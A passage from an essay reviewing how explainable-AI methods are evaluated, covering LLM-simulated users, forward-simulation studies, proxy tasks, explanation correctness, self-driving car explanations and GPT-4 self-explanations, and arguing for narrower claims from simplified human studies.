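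Adding explanations helped three of the four language models tested, but only slightly. In one comparison, a good explanation associated dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while a poor one listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the class. Simulated users averaged 71.2% with either method when telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. Explicitly instructing them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

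Hiding the class names created another shortcut. The researchers invented an explanation that only names the class the classifier chose, so that the concept for "Class_0" is "surgeon". This does not describe how the classifier reached its answer, but it reveals what the hidden label means, so the simulated user can classify the texts itself. This explanation scored higher than every real method in the test. A ranking based on hidden names can therefore place explanations that reveal the labels above explanations that describe the classifier.

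Poché and colleagues do not claim to have shown that simulated users ignore explanations. The explanations may have contained little that the language models didn't already know, and they helped most clearly on a difficult emotion-recognition task where the models did worse without them. The study used models with at most 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning. Larger models might use explanations better, but they would also solve more of the tasks without them.

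### Simulated users and reliance

A simulated user for a decision task has to accept and reject advice roughly as people do. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, checked this against an earlier study of 50 people. Participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The study covered five subject areas and three levels of certainty, giving 15 reliance rates.

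The simulated user closest to the human reliance rates was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, but this simulated user did so 43.2% of the time. It also predicted differences in reliance between subject areas less accurately than assuming there were none. Its errors on those differences averaged 8.3 points, while Wang and Hu estimated that assuming no difference would be off by 4.6 points and repeating the study with new people by about 3.5.

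The simulated user put the 15 rates in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.84, because it relied on confident answers more than on hesitant ones, which is a large and obvious effect. It got the effect of the subject wrong, which is subtler and which a researcher would be more likely to need help with.

Giving the simulated users different personalities did not solve the problem. With one model, it cut the average error in the rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. Wang and Hu tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters, had to guess which certainty phrase went with which question, and varied the wording of answers, not of explanations. Their results are a reason not to measure reliance with these simulated users, but they don't rule out that another language model could do it.

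### The circularity in the validation

Researchers usually check simulated users against simplified human studies because those are the studies available in large numbers. Chen, Johnson and colleagues used forward simulation and tasks for online workers. Four of the five studies that Kenny and colleagues adapted had lay participants. *ConSim* did not compare its rankings with human ones. It relied partly on work by De Bona and colleagues, which, according to Kenny and colleagues, reproduced the conclusions of a single user study. *ConSim* acknowledged that there was "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

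This makes the validation circular if the aim is to learn about real use. A language model that perfectly reproduced the participants in the food study's proxy task would also reproduce their greater trust in the AI that showed similar plates. It would then be wrong about people making their own decisions, who trusted that AI less. Matching the proxy study more closely could not correct this, because the fault lies in the task. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) makes a similar point about questionnaires: if people misread a question, a simulated pilot will predict their answers to the question as they misread it.

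Two good matches in a row can also add up to a poor one. Let r₁ be the correlation between simulated users and volunteers across a set of explanations, and r₂ the correlation between volunteers and the outcome in real use. The correlation between simulated users and the real outcome can then be anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If both correlations are 0.65, the correlation between simulated users and the outcome could be anywhere from −0.16 to 1. It would be r₁r₂, or about 0.42, if simulated users were related to the outcome only through what they share with volunteers. For most explanations, nobody knows r₂.

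SimEvals are less exposed to this problem, since an agent can learn from the real outcome, such as whether a purchase was fraudulent, without copying human behaviour. Researchers need human studies only to find out whether people can use the information the agent found. Two of the comparisons, in the fraud and diabetes studies, also used professionals, but in the fraud study the simulated and human results were both null, and the diabetes study produced some of the worst agreement. More trials with professionals would avoid the circularity. Researchers who run them could cheaply add simulated users and publish both sets of results.

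### Screening candidates before a human study

The researchers who developed these methods mostly want to use simulated users to choose which explanations to test on people. Kenny and colleagues say that they do not expect their results to replace user testing. A laboratory with ten designs and enough money to test three has to choose among them. Many researchers now pick the best-known methods, so simulated users would be useful if they only led to better choices than that.

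How well this works depends on why the filter rejects a design. SHAP's failure in the furniture task is a good reason to reject it, because a SHAP score measures how much the item's length contributed to the price, and the question was what would happen if the length changed. The score didn't contain that information, so people could not get it from the score either. It is riskier to reject an explanation because an agent did equally well without it. The agent may have found the same information in the input, while a busy analyst would have needed the explanation to notice it. Professionals may also know things that are absent from the training data, and so learn more from an explanation than the agent did.

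For screening with language models, Kenny and colleagues recommend trying several models and varying the prompts. Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases where the classifier is wrong and including an explanation that only leaks the label. If that explanation ranks first, the ranking isn't a sound basis for choosing what to test on people. A laboratory should also occasionally include a design that the models rejected in the human study, since otherwise it would never find out that its filter was discarding good designs.

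Simulated users can also help researchers improve a study's questions. *UnexpectedParrots* uses the reasoning that language models write while answering a questionnaire to check whether they interpret each question as intended. An ambiguity found this way is worth fixing even if the models' answers are nothing like people's. Finding no ambiguity is less informative, because *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that language models don't react as people do to small wording changes that alter meaning.

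## Keeping simplified studies with narrower claims

Researchers who can neither run a trial with professionals nor validate a proxy can still run a simplified study, provided they don't treat its result as a prediction of how professionals will use explanations at work. Forward simulation shows what people can learn from an explanation when a task makes them try. It does not show whether a fraud analyst would learn the same thing when busy, or whether learning it would change the analyst's decisions.

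### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Psychologists had this dispute earlier, over laboratory experiments. Critics complained that these experiments used unrepresentative people in artificial settings and so failed to generalise to real life. Douglas Mook replied in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that experimenters often do not intend to generalise. They may instead use a theory to predict what should happen in the laboratory, then check whether it does.

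Mook described four situations in which an artificial setting is acceptable or even preferable, and all four arise in research on explanations. Experimenters may want to know whether something can happen at all, such as whether anyone can work out a model's rule from coloured highlighting. They may be testing a theory's prediction about the laboratory, for example that people will agree with an AI more often when a disguised task stops them from using their own knowledge. They may want to show how strong an effect is by producing it where it shouldn't occur, perhaps by getting people to trust an explanation they've been told is random. Or they may need conditions that don't exist elsewhere, such as an explanation that is exactly 85% correct.

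Mook's argument applies to experiments that test a general idea, but many explainability studies compare explanation methods. If volunteers predict a model's outputs better with LIME than with SHAP, we learn little about human thinking. The result mainly interests people choosing between LIME and SHAP, who, unlike Mook's experimenters, want it to generalise beyond the study.

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), an early study whose co-authors include Doshi-Velez and Kim, fits the defence better. It tested which kinds of complexity make models built from if-then rules hard to use. Participants did three tasks based on simulation, in two subject areas. Some kinds of complexity hurt their performance more than others, and the pattern was similar across the tasks and subjects. These results can help a designer write rules that people can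 follow, but they give no reason to think that a clinic using simpler rules would treat its patients better.

### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Baer and colleagues' experiment with artificial charts is a good recent example of how to run this kind of study. Developers of explanation methods compete on correctness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model, and they assume that more correct explanations give people a better understanding. Baer and colleagues tested that assumption by controlling how correct the explanations were.

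Each chart was a randomly wandering line of 200 points. The researchers added a 30-point-wide peak for Class A or valley for Class B at a random place. The line already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed the highlighting to know which one mattered. The highlighting showed only where to look, so they still had to see whether it was a peak or a valley. The researchers simulated the AI with this rule instead of using a real model, so they knew the correct explanation and could shift the highlighting until it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant region.

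| Correctness of the highlighting | Participants | Average accuracy in predicting the AI | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of ten points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

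Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, beyond which further errors in the explanation make little difference, but the data also fit a steady decline that levels off near chance. Accuracy fell by about 7 points between the 100% and 85% conditions and by about 8 between the 85% and 70% conditions. At 70% it was almost at chance, so further errors could lower it only a little.

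Participants also differed in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly, while many others scored near chance. With 70% or 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. So less correct highlighting seems to have reduced how many people worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

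Because every group saw some highlighting, the experiment can't show whether the 70% version was merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. Developers also can't use it to decide whether raising a real method's score from 0.80 to 0.85 is worthwhile, because nobody knows where existing methods would fall on this scale. The experiment does show that a difference in correctness can have no detectable effect on people, even when they have only the explanation to go on.

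### People who predicted well but named the wrong rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 good predictors in the group with fully correct highlighting, 12 correctly mentioned the local peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and two reported no pattern. Most people in this group who named the right rule also predicted well (12 of 14), but in the group with 85% correct highlighting, only 8 of 17 did.

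Baer and colleagues offer two explanations for the good predictors who named the wrong rule. These people may have learned to associate the shape under the highlighting with a class without accurately understanding how the AI decided. Or they may have known the rule but failed to put it into words, since an abstract squiggle is hard to describe. A single written question can't distinguish between these explanations. The answers were also not always easy to classify, and the two coders initially disagreed on 27 out of 200.

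If the first explanation is right for even some of these participants, a high forward-simulation score shows less than researchers usually assume. It shows that participants can use an explanation to predict the model's answer on cases like those in the test, but not that they can say what the model relies on or judge whether relying on it is sensible. A doctor who wants to reject a prediction because the model used an irrelevant detail needs to do both. Researchers who want to claim that people understood a model should therefore ask participants for the rule as well as the predictions, and those who collect only predictions should call the result prediction accuracy.

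Asking people whether they understood the AI is no substitute for testing whether they can predict it. When the highlighting was fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups where it was 70% and 55% correct, 40% and 37% agreed, although on average they predicted the AI barely better than chance.

The simulated AI was also always right, so any explanation that was correct about the AI was correct about the task too. Because participants never had to catch a mistake, the result has no bearing on overreliance. Baer and colleagues propose that future studies vary the two kinds of correctness separately, for instance by showing people an accurate explanation of a faulty rule.

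### Is forward simulation a minimum requirement?

Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a minimal requirement, arguing that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict a model's behavior in a controlled setting. Failing a forward simulation test would then be a sound reason to reject a method, even if passing it were no reason to adopt the method.

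This holds where an explanation helps people because they learn the model's rule from it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lending model penalises applicants from certain districts. An explanation that helps the auditor find out must contain some information about how the model treats districts, and anyone who learns this should be better at predicting the model's answers for applicants from those districts.

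Other explanations improve decisions without doing much to help people predict the AI's output, so a forward-simulation test could reject them. Explanation B, in the earlier invented example, exposed half of the AI's errors but barely improved predictions. Similarly, highlighting on a scan might lead a radiologist to a faint shadow they would have missed. The radiologist could then make a diagnosis from the shadow itself, without knowing how it affected the model's output.

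The controlled setting also makes failure harder to interpret. Baer and colleagues removed background knowledge so that a good score would have to come from the explanation. This makes success more informative, but a method that fails with volunteers and abstract charts might still work for the specialists it was designed for. A cardiologist who sees highlighting slightly to one side of an abnormal heartbeat will probably notice the heartbeat anyway, whereas participants looking at a meaningless line had no reason to look beside the highlighted region. Baer and colleagues say that expertise could compensate for an incorrect explanation or amplify its effects.

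Before rejecting a method for poor simulation scores, researchers should write down how they expect it to help. If the expected benefit doesn't depend on predicting the model, a low score isn't a reason to reject the method.

### A screening example

A proxy that makes some mistakes can still be a useful filter. Suppose 4 of 20 explanation methods would help people in real use, and the proxy passes 3 of those 4 along with 4 of the other 16. The share of useful methods rises from 20% of the original set to 43% of the seven that pass. A laboratory that can run only seven trials with professionals would then test three useful methods, compared with an average of 1.4 if it picked seven at random. The drawback is that one of the 13 rejected methods would also have helped, and nobody is likely to test it again.

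More generally, let b be the share of methods that are useful at the start, s the share of useful methods that pass, and f the share of useless methods that pass. The useful share among those that pass is

s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

In the example, b is 0.2, s is 0.75 and f is 0.25. If only one method in 20 were useful, the same proxy would raise the share of useful methods from 5% to about 14%, and most of the trials would still test methods that aren't useful. The small average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis suggests that useful methods may be rare.

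If useful methods pass the screen no more often than useless ones (s = f), the formula gives b again and screening achieves nothing. Screening therefore depends on s being larger than f. This is a much weaker assumption than a hospital needs when it uses a proxy to choose between two similar designs, but it is still a claim about real use. A researcher who says a result concerns only forward simulation can't then use it to discard methods without some reason to believe that s is larger than f. An account of how the explanation is supposed to help can provide such a reason, and a few trials with professionals would provide a better one.

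### Simplifying the task but keeping the decision

Researchers can also simplify who takes part and what materials they use while keeping the decision intact. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim et al., 2023), which Chen and Talwalkar discuss, describes a study of matching papers to reviewers that took this approach. At a conference, senior members called meta-reviewers do this matching. With an expert's help, the researchers designed a simpler version for volunteers, who still had to choose the match themselves, so the researchers could measure the quality of their choices.

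This is why the study could detect both the harm done by standard explanation methods and the benefit of highlighting similar passages instead. Those highlights don't explain a model, so they might not have helped volunteers predict what the matching model would do, and a forward-simulation study could easily have missed their value. The volunteers still lacked a meta-reviewer's knowledge of the field, and Chen and Talwalkar caution that even when a task is designed with an expert, researchers need to think carefully about how far its results generalise.

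Which part of a job a simplified study should keep depends on why people want the explanation. Liao and colleagues use the term "usage context" for a situation in which people seek explanations for a particular objective, such as debugging a model, making a decision with its advice, checking that it complies with regulations, or learning about a subject. They compiled criteria for good explanations from earlier work, then surveyed explainability experts and online workers on which ones matter most in each context. Some criteria conflict. An explanation that covers everything the model used is less likely to be compact, and one that stays the same for similar cases will be unfaithful if the model treats those cases differently. A single test is therefore unlikely to suit every context.

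People who make decisions with an AI's advice need to know when the advice is likely to be wrong. Liao and colleagues point out that forward simulation doesn't capture whether an explanation conveys the AI's uncertainty. They suggest showing people the explanation, asking whether the prediction is uncertain, and checking their answers against the truth. This would cost about as much as a forward-simulation study, and Explanation B would probably do well on it. But Liao and colleagues present the idea as speculation, and their survey recorded which criteria people consider important, not which ones improve decisions.

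Kenny and colleagues, who tested language models as stand-ins for participants, recently proposed a similar scheme with a separate measure for each of five purposes. If an explanation is meant to teach, the measure is how well the person later does alone. If it is meant to help an engineer improve a model, the measure is how well the improved model performs. For advice to someone whose loan application was rejected, they multiply whether the person follows the advice by the benefit of following it, so the score is zero if the person ignores the advice or if following it brings no benefit.

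### When predicting the system is the job

Some jobs require people to predict what an AI will do. A safety driver sits in a self-driving car during tests and takes over if the car is about to do something dangerous, which is much easier if the driver can anticipate it. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on safety drivers, first in a real car and then with simplified tasks.

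The car's planner scores 146 possible paths and takes the best one. The researchers added a layer that converts the planner's internal description of each path into probabilities for concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". In the main version, the final scores depend only on these concepts, so the concepts on the dashboard determine what the car does.

Three surprises occurred on a private track. In one, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The display showed that the car was close to another vehicle, so the driver moved the car farther from some parked cars, and it set off again. In another, the car stopped beside a traffic cone while the display showed a stopped vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone, but the car stopped in the same place, apparently for a vehicle that didn't exist.

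In the third and most alarming surprise, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist even though the probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. The researchers later discovered that the planner had not been set up to receive information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit them. An emergency backup system had stopped the car each time. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* points out that a driver who knows this can slow down or take control sooner, and engineers can fix the fault.

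Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of the three events to nine of the company's drivers and engineers and to 30 members of the public. Before and after seeing the explanations, participants chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if the situation changed. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts moved towards the true reason, by changing their answer or adjusting their confidence. People whose beliefs about the reason improved also tended to make better predictions. This study had no comparison group, so some participants may have switched because the display pointed to one of the two options.

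A larger study with 100 people did have a comparison group, which saw information about the car's motion instead of the explanations. The study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. In surprising situations, people with explanations were better at identifying what the car was taking into account, explaining why it acted as it did, and predicting what it would do if something changed. The gain was smallest for prediction, at 0.61 standard deviations. If scores were roughly normally distributed, a random person with explanations would score higher than a random person without them about two times in three. In unsurprising situations, the explanations made no significant difference.

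Here forward simulation comes close to the real job, and the similar results for experts and non-experts give some support to using volunteers. But the researchers paused the recordings to ask their questions, while a driver on the road may have only a second or two to react, and none of the studies measured whether drivers took over in time. The concept detector was also often wrong, with an average precision of 23%. Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors can be informative because they show what the planner hasn't learned to distinguish. For the parked cars, the team used another version of the system, in which the concepts had no influence on the car's path. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from this version may be less faithful to the planner's reasoning, although what the car did after the driver moved it fits the explanation.

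### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

People who rely on language models also have reason to predict their behavior, and the models can write explanations of their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to one question and asked them to predict its answer to a related yes-or-no question. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of the earlier answer, then with it.

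Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Some explanations led participants to wrong predictions. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic.

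The choice of test questions affected participants' accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, participants were right 82% of the time when the second question only changed a word, such as "all" to "some", and 36% of the time when it overturned an assumption in the first. A researcher could make a model look easy or hard to predict by choosing different questions. When Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models, explanations raised accuracy by roughly 15 points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker. A researcher who used these models in place of people would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

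Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict what the model will do. Their human results better support the narrower claim that explanations made people much more confident without clearly making them more accurate. That claim is also more useful to anyone deciding whether to display such explanations.

### How to word the claims

A narrow claim is a past-tense statement of who participated and what they did. The claims in the middle column below follow from the experiments, while those in the right column would need further evidence.

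| Study | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Baer and colleagues | "Participants predicted a simulated AI less accurately when the highlighting covered 70% of the relevant region than when it covered all of it." | "More faithful explanations lead to better decisions." |
| Paper matching | "On a simplified task, volunteers chose worse matches with highlights from standard explanation methods than without them." | "Explanations make conference organisers assign papers badly." |
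| Self-driving cars | "People watching recordings of surprising events predicted the car better with explanations than with data about its motion." | "Explanations prevent accidents in self-driving cars." |
| Hong and Roth | "Volunteers became more confident about predicting GPT-4, with no clear gain in accuracy." | "GPT-4's explanations help users understand it." |

Researchers can add the condition under which they expect a result to carry over. After a forward-simulation study, they might write that they expect fraud analysts to benefit only if the analysts read the explanations as closely as the task made participants read them. A retailer can check this condition by watching how its analysts work, but it can't check a general warning that the results may not generalise.

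### Readers who overgeneralise anyway

Narrower wording may not make much difference. Readers may remember that explanations "improve understanding" and forget that the evidence came from strangers looking at charts. The review of 94 papers that made claims about people in general showed that researchers often generalise too far. Even careful authors find this hard to avoid. Baer and colleagues discuss at length what prediction accuracy leaves out, yet their paper's title refers to "human understanding".

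Researchers can help prevent overgeneralisation by stating a study's limits in the title or abstract, where people will read them. Readers are less likely to misread a claim about prediction accuracy than a claim about "understanding" that is only defined in a later section. Giving up simplified studies wouldn't solve the problem, because readers can overgeneralise just as easily from a trial with three fraud analysts at one retailer, and may be less cautious if the trial is described as "real". Formulas, the usual alternative to simplified studies, include no data on human behaviour, so readers would have to generalise without any.

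The objection is harder to answer when a result's only use is one its authors disclaim. If a company pays for a comparison of two explanation designs and learns that volunteers predicted the model better with the first, it will probably adopt the first, even if the limitations section warns against doing so. Researchers who expect this should build the company's decision into the task, or measure outcomes with some of its staff, instead of relying on a caveat. The experiment on correctness doesn't have this problem, because developers already assume that a higher correctness score means a better-informed reader, and a narrowly worded result is enough to show that they need to test that assumption.
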